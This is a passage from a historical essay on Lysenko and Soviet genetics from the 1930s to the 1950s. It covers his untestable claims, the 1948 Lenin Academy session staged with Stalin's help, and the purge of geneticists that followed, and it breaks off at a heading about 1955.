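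Most biologists expected crowded seedlings to compete for water and light. Lysenko had denied in a magazine article of November 1947 that members of one species compete with each other at all, and four scientists at Moscow State University had published a reply that same month. He argued that oak seedlings planted in a group helped one another to resist the steppe grasses. Young plants in harsh places do sometimes shelter their neighbours, and foresters could have found out whether young oaks did so on the steppe by planting a few trial plantations.

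The state planted trees in clusters on a huge scale, and foresters soon reported heavy losses. Lysenko replied that surplus seedlings died by "self-thinning", which served the species by leaving room for the rest, and he denied that this was competition. Because he attributed survival to cooperation and death to self-thinning, neither outcome could count against his theory.

Zhivotovsky calls the scheme a success. He accepts that many of the trees died later as they competed for space, but says that most clusters produced at least one tree and often two or three. Even if this is right, it does not show that the seedlings helped each other. If six acorns go into each cluster and each has a one-in-four chance of surviving, whatever its neighbours do, the chance that all six die is 0.75 to the sixth power, or 18 per cent. So 82 per cent of the clusters would contain a tree, and nearly half would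 contain two or more, which is about what Zhivotovsky describes, without any cooperation. A proper test would compare the survival of acorns sown in clusters with that of acorns sown singly in the same ground.

Lysenko's account of heredity was equally hard to refute. He taught that a plant responds most readily to new conditions as it passes from one stage of development to the next. If another laboratory chilled its wheat and failed to change its heredity, he could say that it had chilled the plants at the wrong stage. He also taught that a hybrid's dominant traits would come from whichever parent was better suited to the conditions. A breeder could test this rule by specifying those conditions beforehand. But if the breeder looked at the hybrid first and then decided which parent the conditions had favoured, any result would fit the rule.

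### The butterfat herd

At Gorki Leninskie in the 1950s, Lysenko turned to dairy cattle. Jersey cows give very rich milk but little of it, so he crossed Jersey bulls with cows of larger breeds that gave more. The cross was ordinary, but he made the unusual claim that the resulting bulls would keep passing on the trait for rich milk at nearly full strength, even to descendants with little Jersey ancestry, as long as the farm fed the pregnant cows generously.

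Classical genetics predicts that the fat content of the milk will decline steadily, because many genes affect it and each further cross with ordinary cows halves the Jersey contribution. If the genes' effects simply add up, crossing a Jersey line at 5.5 per cent fat with an ordinary line at 3.5 gives an average of 4.5 per cent, and further crosses with the ordinary line give 4.0 and then 3.75.

Other farms bought Lysenko's bulls on official advice, then had to wait about four years to learn what milk the bulls' daughters would give. A cow carries a calf for nine months, the calf needs more than two years before she has one of her own, and her first full milk record takes most of another year. In the meantime, the farms had only the figures from Gorki Leninskie, where Lysenko controlled the feeding, the choice of animals and the records. An official inspection of Lysenko's farm in 1965, after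 Khrushchev's fall, confirmed that the milk lost its richness in later crosses.

### What an accusation does to the evidence

Many honest researchers blame bad weather or clumsy assistants for a failed experiment. They are often wrong, which wastes time, but critics keep their own laboratories and can repeat the work in better weather. Researchers who blame their assistants can also train them and try again.

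In the Soviet Union of the 1930s, anyone who produced an unwelcome result could be accused of sabotage and arrested, and everyone else with similar results knew it. Merl gives an example from before Lysenko's rise to power. Moisei Vol'f, one of the designers of the first five-year plan for farming, had publicly expressed doubts about rushing peasants into collective farms. The authorities arrested him early in 1933, at the height of the famine he had reason to fear, and executed him soon afterwards.

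In the example of the thousand farms where the treatment does nothing, the average reported gain is about 53 kilograms per hectare if half the farms with a loss report it. If the police then arrest a few agronomists for wrecking, and only one losing farm in ten still dares to report, the average rises to about 130 kilograms. Actual yields have not changed, but an official comparing the two sets of returns would see an improvement after the arrests, and could conclude in good faith that there had been wreckers and that removing them had helped.

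An official who mistakenly backed a method would have no easy way to discover his error. If people were afraid to report failure, he would hear few complaints whether or not the method worked. He could find out only through a trial run by someone who had nothing to fear from the result. After Lysenko became president of the Lenin Academy in 1938, the institutes and experimental stations that might have run such a trial answered to him.

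## How critics lost their posts, 1936–1947

Lysenko's opponents had tried to stop him before he became president of the Lenin Academy. By 1936 his growing influence on research, teaching and farm policy alarmed them, and they pressed for a public debate. That December the academy held a week-long special session on "issues of genetics". Vavilov, Konstantinov and Lisitsyn spoke against Lysenko, as did Nikolai Kol'tsov, a founder of Russian genetics, and Hermann Muller, by then a senior geneticist at Vavilov's Institute of Genetics.

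As deJong-Lambert and Krementsov describe the session, the geneticists criticised Lysenko's theory and experimental technique, while Lysenko's group attacked geneticists for their associations. Genetics had historical links with eugenics, the movement to improve human populations by controlling who has children, which the Soviet government had banned in 1930. Lysenko's side used these links to argue that genetics was racist, fascist and foreign. The geneticists replied that their theory was materialist, as Marxism required, and that they were campaigning against racism. They planned a panel on the subject for the international genetics congress due in Moscow in August 1937. These replies were true, but they were irrelevant to whether Lysenko could change the heredity of wheat.

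The Academy responded by allocating considerable funds to expand genetics research, but the geneticists lost ground with the party. At the end of 1936 the Politburo, the party's highest office, called off the Moscow congress. Krementsov (1996), in *A "Second Front" in Soviet Genetics*, reports that geneticists persuaded the Politburo a few months later to allow a congress in 1938, but the international organisers chose Edinburgh in 1939 instead. The organisers nominated Vavilov as president and invited about fifty Soviet geneticists, but the Soviet authorities let none of them go.

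### Twelve of fifty-two

The secret police had more influence than the debate on who would run the Academy. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, the authorities shot 12 of its 52 academicians on false charges between 1936 and 1938. The dead included the president, Muralov, and his deputies Bondarenko and Meister, whom Lysenko had complained about in April 1937.

In 1938 Lysenko became president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences and a deputy head of the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature. In 1939 he joined the USSR Academy of Sciences and its ruling council, the Presidium. He used these positions to put his allies into key posts across biology and farm research. Between 1937 and 1939, his Michurinist biology entered the textbooks of schools, agricultural colleges and universities.

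A president with this much patronage could change what researchers did without giving orders. Vavilov gave an example in his speech of October 1939. Lysenko taught that grafting a shoot of one plant onto another could blend their heredity, just as cross-pollination does. Vavilov had recently toured the breeding stations and found staff, especially the younger ones, giving up ordinary crosses for grafts. The Polar Station had dropped its wheat and barley hybrids altogether. Lysenko interrupted several times, demanding to know who had proposed this and where. Vavilov could not name an order and answered, "Obviously, under your influence." Lysenko retorted that his influence had lasted only a year and Vavilov's more than twenty.

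Lysenko's views also became official instructions. Seed growers kept different varieties of rye a kilometre apart to stop them crossing. Lysenko argued that live rye pollen drifts much further, so something other than distance must keep the varieties distinct. He ignored the possibility that a kilometre kept out most of the stray pollen, which would justify the rule. The Commissariat of Agriculture cut the distance to 200 metres.

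### Philosophers as judges

Vavilov made that speech at the second debate, which followed the geneticists' letter to Zhdanov. The debate ran from 7 to 14 October at the Marx-Engels-Lenin Institute, with 53 speakers. The party philosophers who edited *Under the Banner of Marxism*, the country's main philosophy journal, judged it.

Most of the arguments repeated those of 1936, but both sides changed some of them to suit the government's foreign policy after the Soviet Union signed a pact with Nazi Germany in August 1939. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov note that Lysenko had to stop calling genetics a fascist science, and that the geneticists had to say less about their colleagues' opposition to fascism.

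Vavilov closed with five proposals. He asked for a genetics journal, translations of recent foreign textbooks, and further conferences. His other two proposals could have settled the dispute by experiment. He wanted full support for experiments, including those based on conflicting views, and a rule that breeders should adopt only methods that had passed exact tests.

The philosopher Mark Mitin gave the verdict in Pravda, the party newspaper, on 7 December. In the English version, *Towards the Advancement of Soviet Genetics* (Mitin, 1939), he accepted that Mendel had discovered real regularities and wanted research on chromosomes to continue, but he told geneticists to abandon the gene, which he called "metaphysical from start to finish". He argued that if genes determined an animal's characteristics, a butterfly's egg would have to contain genes for the caterpillar, the chrysalis and the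 butterfly, and he rejected this as far too simple. It turned out to be correct, since an insect carries the genes for all its stages from the start, and different ones become active as it develops.

He was fairer about conduct, defending the right to disagree and saying that science should expel any administrator who hindered theoretical disputes. Party officials did rebuke Lysenko for using his powers against his opponents' institutions, but they left him in all his posts and endorsed his charge that genetics was impractical and contrary to Darwin. The geneticists therefore had permission to argue, but Lysenko could still appoint laboratory heads.

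### Vavilov's arrest

In June 1939, four months before Vavilov spoke, Prezent and Lysenko sent an official complaint to Viacheslav Molotov, the head of government, calling Vavilov's public statements anti-Soviet. They accused him and other geneticists of trying to create the impression that the Soviet Union persecuted science.

Military Review's *The flourishing of "proletarian science"*, a popular history without notes or references, quotes a letter that the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, sent to Molotov on 16 July. Beria asks for consent to arrest Vavilov because he and his school had campaigned to discredit Lysenko as a scientist. If the quotation is accurate, the police were treating criticism of Lysenko, the Academy's president, as grounds for arrest three months before the party invited Vavilov to criticise him in public.

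The introduction to the English translation of Mitin's article cited the October conference as evidence that rumours of Vavilov's arrest were false, which they were at the time. Police arrested him on 6 August 1940, during a plant-collecting expedition in western Ukraine, without telling his family or colleagues. His son Yuri Vavilov, who published documents from the case in *В долгом поиске* ("Long Search", 2008), gives the charges as treason, spying and wrecking. According to Military Review, the investigator submitted his list of expert witnesses to Lysenko for approval. A court sentenced Vavilov to death in July 1941, and the authorities commuted the sentence to twenty years in the camps in 1942. He died in the Saratov prison hospital on 26 January 1943.

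Vavilov's arrest gave Lysenko control of the Institute of Genetics, which he had failed to win from within. *The Institute of Genetics from 1939 to 1940* (Saito, 2013) finds that around April 1940 geneticists there still had more influence than Lysenko's followers and resisted his attempts to build a base. Lysenko became director a few months later. Kol'tsov died the same year, and one of Lysenko's followers took over his Institute of Experimental Biology. By the end of 1940 Lysenko and his allies controlled almost every major centre of genetics and plant breeding in the two academies. Geneticists kept some university departments and a few laboratories, where teaching and criticism continued.

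Iogann Eichfeld, a former student of Vavilov's who had sided with Lysenko, took over Vavilov's plant institute in Leningrad and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. Borinskaya and colleagues give a partial count of the institute's losses over the whole period of repression, listing at least 10 leading researchers who were shot or died in prison, 12 who survived long terms of prison or exile, and more than 26 who were dismissed after Vavilov's arrest.

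### Which deaths belong to the dispute

Some of these people would probably have died even without the dispute over heredity. Viktoria Matskevich, for example, worked at the plant institute and was a close friend of Vavilov's wife. The police arrested her in 1937 on a false charge of spying, and a court sentenced her to be shot. The authorities exiled her husband, a colleague at the institute, to the Arkhangelsk region. Yuri Vavilov's account does not connect her case with genetics, and the police were making similar arrests throughout the country.

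The 12 academicians are harder to classify. Lysenko had complained about Muralov and his deputies shortly before their deaths, which suggests a connection, but the purge was killing senior officials everywhere. Many of the dead scientists had opposed Lysenko, but this also proves little. Borinskaya and colleagues say that most geneticists and agronomists opposed him, so even if the police had picked their victims at random, most would have been his opponents. A proper test would compare the death rates among his critics and his supporters, but the exact losses are unknown. *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, a history of the field, goes further and says the destruction was largely aimed at geneticists, above all those who studied human heredity.

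That description fits the arrests around Vavilov better than the purge as a whole. Lysenko had publicly accused two geneticists of obstructing his methods: Vavilov and Georgii Karpechenko, who was known for crossing cabbage with radish. Military Review reports that the authorities shot Karpechenko in July 1941 for criminal activity under Vavilov's leadership, and that the cytologist Grigorii Levitskii, also implicated in the case, died in a prison hospital in 1942.

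Even Vavilov's death had more than one cause. In the early 1930s, before Lysenko had made much of his theory of heredity, the police began extracting confessions that named Vavilov as the leader of a group responsible for famine. They could have used these confessions against him at any time. Borinskaya and colleagues say that the complaint of June 1939 prompted the arrest, although the police waited another fourteen months to make it. Vavilov told his interrogators in August 1940 that the case came from his disagreements with certain people over science and official work. Most likely, the charges came from the general terror, and the police acted on them because of the dispute.

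Lysenko gained from the deaths whether or not he caused them. Muralov's execution, for example, left vacant the presidency that Lysenko later took.

### The "second front"

The German invasion of June 1941 interrupted the dispute and made Britain and the United States Soviet allies. The Soviet government wanted them to open a second front in Europe, so it encouraged its scientists to write to Western colleagues who might influence their governments. According to Krementsov, the Soviet society for foreign cultural relations had 130 pages of scientific correspondence with Americans in its files for June 1936 to December 1940, and several thousand pages for 1943 alone.

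Geneticists had more foreign contacts than most scientists, and they began to ask them for help. Anton Zhebrak, a wheat geneticist who was well connected in the party, wrote to the Central Committee secretary Georgii Malenkov at the end of 1944 that Lysenko was damaging the country's scientific reputation. In May 1945 he discussed genetics with Molotov, then went to San Francisco as a Belorussian delegate to the founding conference of the United Nations. During the trip he lectured at Berkeley and asked American geneticists for support. One of them, Michael Lerner, passed on the message: "It will not be too long before Lysenko has enough rope to hang himself." Krementsov thinks Molotov may have approved Zhebrak's approach to the Americans, though the evidence is circumstantial.

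American geneticists decided that the best way to discredit Lysenko was to let people read his work. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian geneticist who had stayed in the United States, translated Lysenko's *Heredity and Its Variability*, trying to keep the style of the original. The translation came out in 1946, and his colleagues arranged hostile reviews in the main American and British journals. The reviewers kept to the science, since attacking the Soviet system would have harmed the people they wanted to help. For the same reason, Dobzhansky's colleagues asked J. B. S. Haldane, a British geneticist and prominent Communist, for a review. He declined, saying he had not read the book.

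In Moscow the campaign worked for about two years. In March 1946 the biology division of the USSR Academy of Sciences proposed a new genetics institute outside Lysenko's control. That December the Academy elected the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin a corresponding member over Lysenko's objections. In spring 1947 Moscow University hosted the first national genetics conference since 1932, with about eighty speakers, and in May Zhebrak became president of the Belorussian Academy of Sciences. But many people were still afraid of Lysenko. When Western geneticists suggested holding the next international congress in the Soviet Union, Leon Orbeli, who headed the biology division, was interested but let them know he would not press for it while Lysenko remained strong.

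Lysenko's supporters complained to the party about these foreign contacts. In August 1946 the party cell at the Lenin Academy sent Zhdanov translations of fourteen Western publications on the controversy, together with an article that Zhebrak had published in the American journal *Science*. He did not answer this or a second letter two months later.

In summer 1947 Soviet policy turned from cooperation with the former allies to confrontation. Writing for Americans, which had counted as a service to the alliance in 1945, was now treated as evidence of disloyalty, and Lysenko's camp attacked Zhebrak and Dubinin in the press. According to Time's *Dear Teacher* (1948), Pravda denounced Zhebrak for admitting in *Science* that many Russian geneticists still upheld Mendel's laws. Officials had kept the article on file for a year without acting on it.

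Krementsov concludes that the party leadership had no fixed preference for Lysenko in these years and chose whom to support according to the needs of foreign and domestic policy. Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was certain to win, because Stalin believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics and wanted someone to blame for the postwar famine. The unanswered letters of 1946 support Krementsov's view, at least for the officials below Stalin. But the geneticists had gained only posts and plans that the party could cancel, and Lysenko was still president of the Lenin Academy when he wrote to Stalin for help in October 1947.

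## The August 1948 session of the Lenin Academy

Lysenko's letter to Stalin of 27 October 1947 reported on the first harvest of branching wheat, which was poor. The biologist Zhores Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko* ("Stalin and Lysenko"), gives yields of 500 kilograms per hectare at Odessa, half the regional average, and between 400 and 3,000 at Lysenko's own farm near Moscow. At Omsk, frost had destroyed the whole crop. Lysenko also wrote that Western countries developed the geneticists' theory for "reactionary purposes of eugenics, racism" rather than for farming, and he asked for administrative measures to support Michurinist biology in research and teaching.

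Stalin answered four days later and wrote mostly about the wheat. He said it was a southern plant and Lysenko had sown it where it suited him. Odessa was too dry and Moscow had too little sun, so Lysenko should try near Kiev or in western Ukraine. In only a few lines on theory, Stalin wrote that Michurin's view was the only scientific one, that people who denied the inheritance of acquired characteristics did not deserve much discussion, and that "The future belongs to Michurin."

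Borinskaya and colleagues read Stalin's reply as a promise that the party would support Lysenko. But in the full text that Medvedev prints, Stalin promises government support for the wheat trials and does not mention the measures Lysenko had asked for. He told Lysenko what he believed but did not order anyone to act on it. That winter, biologists criticised Lysenko at two conferences at Moscow University and one at the USSR Academy of Sciences. The party's propaganda department silently permitted all three, according to Kojevnikov's *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work* (1998).

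### Yuri Zhdanov's lecture

In December 1947 Yuri Zhdanov, a chemist in his late twenties, took charge of that department's science section. His father, Andrei Zhdanov, was the Central Committee secretary responsible for ideology, and Stalin had recommended Yuri for the job. Several of Lysenko's opponents came to Yuri to complain. On 10 April 1948 he lectured party propagandists on disputed questions in Darwinism.

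In Kojevnikov's account of the lecture, Zhdanov sided only partly with Lysenko's critics. He presented the dispute as one between two Soviet schools, not between Soviet and bourgeois science, and said that both schools had achievements and had gone to extremes. But he added that Lysenko had no right to call himself Michurin's only follower and had done direct damage by suppressing other approaches. He wanted to end monopolies in every field of research. He told his audience that he was giving his personal opinion.

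Lysenko had not been invited but soon knew what Zhdanov had said. Kojevnikov writes that he listened in secret, while Medvedev says that the philosopher Mark Mitin gave him the text. On 17 April he complained to Stalin and the elder Zhdanov, presenting himself as a loyal scientist outside the party who could not tell whether he had lost its trust. After a month without an answer, he wrote to the agriculture minister, Ivan Benediktov, offering to resign as president of the Lenin Academy. The offer was shrewd, whether or not he meant it, because the Central Committee controlled appointments to the presidency. Medvedev explains that the minister therefore could not accept the resignation, and the country's leaders had to decide.

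According to the diary of Viacheslav Malyshev, a deputy head of government, quoted by Medvedev, Stalin complained at a meeting on 31 May that Yuri Zhdanov had offered a personal opinion when the party allowed only party opinions. Stalin conceded that Lysenko had faults and had made mistakes, "as a scientist and as a man", and that someone had to control him. But he said that trying to destroy Lysenko as a scientist meant helping people like Zhebrak, who had sought American support in 1945. Stalin therefore knew of at least some of Lysenko's failings when he decided to back him.

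Yuri Zhdanov wrote Stalin a letter of self-criticism and kept his post. His father, Andrei Zhdanov, lost power in July, when his chief rival, Georgii Malenkov, took over the Central Committee's Secretariat. Kojevnikov finds it hard to say whether the lecture contributed to Andrei's fall or whether his fall helped Lysenko.

### Thirty-five new academicians

Andrei Zhdanov had planned to settle the matter with a party resolution, at a meeting run by his own officials. According to Medvedev, Stalin rejected the plan and insisted that Lysenko give the report himself at a scientific conference. On 15 July the Politburo authorised the report. It also approved a proposal from farm officials to appoint Michurinists to the Lenin Academy, which gained 35 new full members. Only 47 academicians attended the session, so if all the new members came, they made up about three-quarters of the academicians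 present.

A resolution would have been quicker than a session, but Kojevnikov argues that Soviet politicians, while claiming the right to rule on the philosophy of a science, accepted that they needed experts to settle its specific problems. They therefore borrowed the congress from their own party's procedures. Members could argue before a congress met, but once it had voted, the losers had to "disarm", which meant they had to stop arguing and disband their groups. The organisers of a congress had to secure a majority beforehand, as did Lysenko, who had many supporters in the Lenin Academy. The USSR Academy of Sciences had as good a claim to judge biological theory and might have interfered, so the organisers worked fast, and most of his opponents elsewhere did not hear of the session in time.

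### Stalin edits the report

Stalin received the draft of Lysenko's report on 23 July and went through all 49 pages. Malenkov and Lysenko came to his Kremlin office at 10:10 p.m. on 27 July, and he spent about an hour explaining his corrections. Lysenko later kept the marked copy in his office to show to guests. The historians Kirill Rossianov and V. Esakov found the original in the party archives in the early 1990s, and Medvedev summarises their findings.

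Stalin's biggest cut to Lysenko's draft was a section on the false foundations of "bourgeois biology". Where Lysenko had claimed that all science is based on class, Stalin wrote in the margin, "Ha, ha, ha... and mathematics? And Darwin?" He crossed out "bourgeois" throughout, changing a "bourgeois world view" to an "idealist" one and "bourgeois genetics" to "reactionary genetics". He also removed "Soviet" from the title, leaving "On the Situation in Biological Science".

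The labels "bourgeois" and "idealist" give different reasons for rejecting genetics. If a theory is false because it is bourgeois, then truth depends on the class a scientist belongs to or serves, and the same argument would rule out mathematics and Darwin, whom both sides claimed. "Idealist" was also an insult in Soviet philosophy, but it meant that a theory replaced real causes with something immaterial, which would make it wrong in any country. Stalin's note suggests that he believed in one scientific truth for everybody, which makes it harder to explain the affair as Marxist class doctrine applied to biology. Medvedev thinks that the atomic bomb had impressed Stalin. In February 1946 Stalin had publicly promised that Soviet scientists, given enough help, would catch up with foreign science and overtake it, which would make little sense if Soviet and foreign science were different kinds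 of knowledge.

The geneticists gained nothing from this, because Stalin was confident that he knew the truth. He added a sentence on the dispute between the Lamarckians, who believed that offspring inherit acquired characteristics, and the followers of August Weismann, a German biologist who held that reproductive cells are independent of the rest of the body. In the English edition of Lysenko's report, the sentence states that the Lamarckians "were closer to the truth". Stalin also wrote "And what about Weismann?" beside a passage attacking two other geneticists. Lysenko and his staff promptly added twelve paragraphs against Weismann.

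Stalin's edits left some of the class argument in place. The published report still has a section headed "Two worlds—two ideologies in biology" and still sets a "new Soviet biology" against reactionary biology abroad, so readers of the report in *Pravda* would have had trouble guessing that Stalin had laughed at the idea of class-based science.

### Fifty-six speakers

The session opened at the Ministry of Agriculture on the evening of 31 July. Pavel Lobanov, a deputy minister, chaired it at Lysenko's suggestion, and Lysenko read his report. The published verbatim record, *О положении в биологической науке* ("On the situation in biological science", 1948), puts the attendance at about 700, including agronomists, livestock specialists and economists as well as biologists. One of its three editors was Vsevolod Stoletov, the deputy director of Lysenko's Institute of Genetics, so the record is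 more reliable on who spoke and when than on the mood in the hall.

Of the 56 people who spoke in the debate, 8 defended genetics. In the record, the geneticist Iosif Rapoport spoke fourteenth and the physiologist Boris Zavadovskii thirty-third. The other six were all among the last fifteen speakers. So for most of the week, the audience heard speaker after speaker praise Lysenko and denounce his opponents.

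The count of eight dissenters among 56 speakers is a poor measure of what Soviet biologists thought. Fifteen of the speakers who supported Lysenko were newly appointed academicians, and most of his critics were absent because nobody had told them about the session. Rapoport learned of it by chance at the last moment and had difficulty getting into the building. Kojevnikov remarks that there were just enough dissenters to make the opposition look militant but tiny.

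Rapoport worked on chemicals that cause mutations, and he argued that they could speed up breeding by giving breeders more variants to choose from. He also answered the charge that geneticists were enemies of Darwin, saying that Lysenko's theory was the one that did not fit with natural selection. (If surroundings change a plant's heredity in the direction it needs, selection plays little part in adaptation.) Five years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA, he predicted that biologists would soon understand what genes are made of and how they work, and that the practical benefits would be enormous.

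The report attacked by name the evolutionist Ivan Schmalhausen, one of the four scientists who had replied to Lysenko's magazine article in November 1947. Schmalhausen denied that he had ever treated heredity as isolated from the environment. He explained how Darwinians connect the two: mutations arise regardless of need, the environment affects which of them survive, and adaptation builds up through selection. He also showed how little biology Prezent and his associates knew.

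Other defenders argued that genetics was useful to farming. Zavadovskii pointed to the millions of hectares under wheat and rye varieties that geneticists had bred. Zhebrak and another geneticist, Sos Alikhanian, warned that a ban would harm agriculture. Lysenko answered that breeders had picked several of the best-known varieties out of mixed local crops, by a method older than modern genetics. He asked the wheat breeder Shekhurdin whether one of them had already been growing in the local wheat, and a voice from the hall answered, "Certainly it was." Lysenko's point was fair for those varieties, but Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov's, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, which he credited to Michurinist biology at the session.

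Vasilii Nemchinov, a statistician who headed the Timiryazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow, rejected the accusation that he had driven out Michurinists. He defended Zhebrak and Konstantinov, who both worked under him. Konstantinov's station trials had found almost no gain from vernalization. When Prezent mocked Nemchinov for having a view on genetics at all, he called out, "And why shouldn't I have one?"

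The botanist Petr Zhukovskii was more conciliatory. He invited Lysenko to write a textbook and promised to accept his method if it worked in practice. He also complained that the debate was unfair and asked for another free discussion elsewhere. The Lysenkoist Nikolai Nuzhdin had already rejected that idea, saying that discussion had ended with the debate of 1939 and that the geneticists had since been engaged in factional struggle. Prezent, who spoke last, declared that the Michurinists would not debate with geneticists but would go on exposing them.

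### The announcement of 7 August

Sources disagree about when Lysenko gave his closing speech. An English extract, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), is dated 5 August. According to the verbatim record, the ninth sitting adjourned until 11 a.m. on 7 August, and Lysenko gave the speech at the tenth sitting that morning.

Lobanov reported that 72 people had signed up to speak and 56 had spoken. Those present voted unanimously to end the debate. Lysenko then said that someone had sent up a note asking what the Central Committee thought of his report. "The Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it," he answered, and everyone rose and applauded. According to Medvedev, Stalin had already told Lysenko on 27 July to make the announcement, and the Central Committee had not considered the report. *Pravda* printed Yuri Zhdanov's letter of self-criticism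 on the morning of Lysenko's announcement.

Kojevnikov thinks the party withheld its approval until the end to test whether Lysenko could control the field and win support without it. On 6 August the Central Committee's agricultural department sent Malenkov a long report to show that most of the session supported Lysenko. But Lysenko was known to have powerful friends, and *Pravda* had printed his speech on 4 August, so the test was hardly fair. Because of the delay, eight scientists put their views on record before anyone told them they were contradicting the party.

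Lysenko then presented tomatoes as evidence that grafting could mix the heredity of two plants. Zhukovskii had doubted this and had said he would reconsider if he saw it happen. Lysenko had grafted a variety with divided leaves and yellow fruit onto one with undivided leaves and red fruit. Seed from the red-fruited stock mostly grew into plants like the stock, but six plants had divided leaves, and some of these bore yellow fruit. Zhukovskii suspected stray pollen. Lysenko replied that crossing the two varieties always gives red fruit in the first generation, so pollen could not explain the yellow fruit.

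Lysenko was right about the cross, although his reasoning relied on Mendel's rules. But a few stray seeds from the grafted variety could also have produced plants with divided leaves and yellow fruit. To rule out stray pollen and seeds, he would have needed to cover the flowers and grow ungrafted plants from the same batches of seed for comparison, and he did not mention doing either.

Zhukovskii spoke next and announced that he was joining the Michurinists. He said he had decided late the night before and telephoned Lobanov for permission to speak. He denied that Zhdanov's letter had anything to do with it. By his account, Lobanov had told him in front of the whole session that they were not on the same road, and after a sleepless night he had concluded that his earlier speech was unworthy of a Communist and a Soviet scientist. He added that he still believed in competition between members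 of one species, which Lysenko denied.

Alikhanian and the biologist I. M. Poliakov recanted at the same sitting, and four other defenders did so later. Rapoport refused. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for ten years. Borinskaya and colleagues describe the expulsion as a heavier punishment than losing a job.

On 6 August, a geneticist who said that cold does not turn spring wheat into winter wheat was making a claim that opponents could test by growing wheat. After the announcement, the same claim contradicted the Central Committee, and experimental results could not clear the person who made it. Officials could now judge biologists without understanding the dispute, by asking whether they accepted the decisions of the session. People who had stayed out of the argument now had to answer as well.

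### Dismissals

Within days, the Central Committee's Secretariat began replacing the heads of institutions. It gave Nemchinov's post at the Timiryazev academy to Stoletov. Prezent took over the biology faculty at Moscow University from Sergei Iudentsev, another of the four who had replied to Lysenko in 1947. Schmalhausen lost his department there and then all his duties at the USSR Academy of Sciences.

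On 23 August Sergei Kaftanov, the minister of higher education, ordered universities and colleges to dismiss everyone who had "actively fought against Michurinists" and had failed to bring up students in the Michurinist spirit. He also told the heads of these institutions to reorganise teaching and research around the doctrine and to root out genetics. Moscow University dismissed the entire staff of its departments of genetics and Darwinism. The Timiryazev academy dismissed Zhebrak and Konstantinov, and Lysenko took charge of its department of genetics and breeding. In Tomsk, Siberia, more than fifty people lost their posts.

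Borinskaya and colleagues take their totals from Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics. He counted 127 teachers dismissed in the autumn of 1948, including 66 professors. Kojevnikov writes that the ministry replaced more than a hundred professors, perhaps using "professor" more loosely. Strunnikov put the wider total of people dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions after the session at several thousand, many of whom kept some kind of work.

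The USSR Academy of Sciences was able to carry out its own purge, so it lost fewer people than the universities did. At a meeting of its Presidium on 24–26 August, the Academy's president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, criticised it for its "neutrality" between the two schools and declared Lysenko's ideas correct. Vavilov, the younger brother of Nikolai Vavilov, wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful." Leon Orbeli, the head of the biology division, failed to repent convincingly, and Aleksandr Oparin, a supporter of Lysenko, replaced him. The Presidium's closing resolution, which appears in English as *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948), removed senior biologists, shut genetics laboratories, and ordered new research plans and editorial boards.

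The authorities also withdrew and destroyed several textbooks, including Schmalhausen's on Darwinism. Kaftanov wanted to remove a number of biology books from public libraries, and the propaganda department agreed, but the Secretariat rejected the proposal. Laboratories lost their mutant strains and prepared specimens. The strains were harder to replace than books because they survive only while someone keeps breeding them. Once a strain has died out, a geneticist has to find the mutation again or get the strain from a colleague elsewhere.

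The state printed 200,000 copies of the session's proceedings before the end of August, so that biologists everywhere could read the views they were now required to accept. Many renounced their own views and stayed in their posts. Sergei Chetverikov, who had taught genetics at Gorki University, resigned because he could not renounce genetics, and said that no geneticist would have believed him if he had claimed to. Three scientists took their own lives: the mycologist Konstantin Murashinskii, whom officials had accused of fascism; the ornithologist Aleksandr Promptov; and Dmitrii Sabinin, who had signed the 1947 reply to Lysenko. Iurii Polianskii, a war veteran who lost his post at Leningrad University, said in 1987 that people had been afraid of breaking under torture and incriminating their friends, not afraid for themselves.

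## How genetics returned, 1952–1965

In August 1948 Lysenko's supporters promised to transform Soviet farming in the shortest possible time. By 1952 they had not done so, and people began writing to Stalin about it. Rychkov (2021), in *К Вам одному я и обращаюсь со своей болью* ("I appeal just to you with my pain"), studied such letters in the party archives. In February the biologist N. L. Timofeeva-Sakharova told Stalin that Lysenko was discrediting Soviet science and deceiving everyone. A complaint from the leaders of the Ukrainian party and government was harder to dismiss. They reported that the Lenin Academy's institutes in Ukraine were still relying mainly on pre-war research, and that Lysenko took little interest in questions he had not raised himself.

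Lysenko's position had already weakened a little. Pollock (2009), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, describes harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee in Stalin's last years. He connects it with a wider shift in Soviet ideology from party-mindedness towards scientific truthfulness. Prezent's loss of all his posts and his party membership in 1951 is poor evidence of this shift, and Pollock doesn't rely on it. He thinks it was more likely part of the campaign against "cosmopolitans", since Prezent was Jewish.

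According to Yuri Zhdanov's memoirs, which Rychkov cites, Stalin told Malenkov in the summer of 1952 to end Lysenko's monopoly in biology, bring his opponents into the leadership of the Lenin Academy and set up a commission. Lysenko and his supporters sat on the commission, however, and it produced only a draft resolution urging agricultural science to catch up with the needs of production. Zhdanov had been on the losing side in 1948 and may have remembered Stalin's order as firmer than it was. But party files partly support his account. Pollock found that officials had gathered many of the critical letters into one folder for a Secretariat meeting on 16 August.

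Some of the criticism reached print at the end of 1952, when *Botanicheskii zhurnal* ("Botanical Journal") published articles by Nikolai Turbin and N. D. Ivanov attacking Lysenko's new theory of species. The theory held that one species could turn abruptly into another, and that a wheat plant could produce grains of rye. Borinskaya and colleagues say that Stalin permitted Turbin's article. Turbin had himself gained from the events of 1948, when he took over the genetics department at Leningrad University after the authorities dismissed Mikhail Lobashev. The subject was also fairly safe, because a critic could attack Lysenko on species in the name of Darwin, whom the party admired, without challenging the ban on genetics.

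Stalin died on 5 March 1953, so nobody can know how far he would have let this go. Borinskaya and colleagues read the events of 1951 and 1952 as signs that Lysenko was about to lose power, but the fate of the commission suggests that Lysenko might have kept it for some time.

Nikita Khrushchev, who became the party's leader that year, also faced a farm crisis. Lysenko again promised much larger harvests and won Khrushchev's support. In *Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony*, the historian Hiroshi Ichikawa emphasises how cheap Lysenko's methods were, which had also made them attractive in 1931.

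### The letter of October 1955

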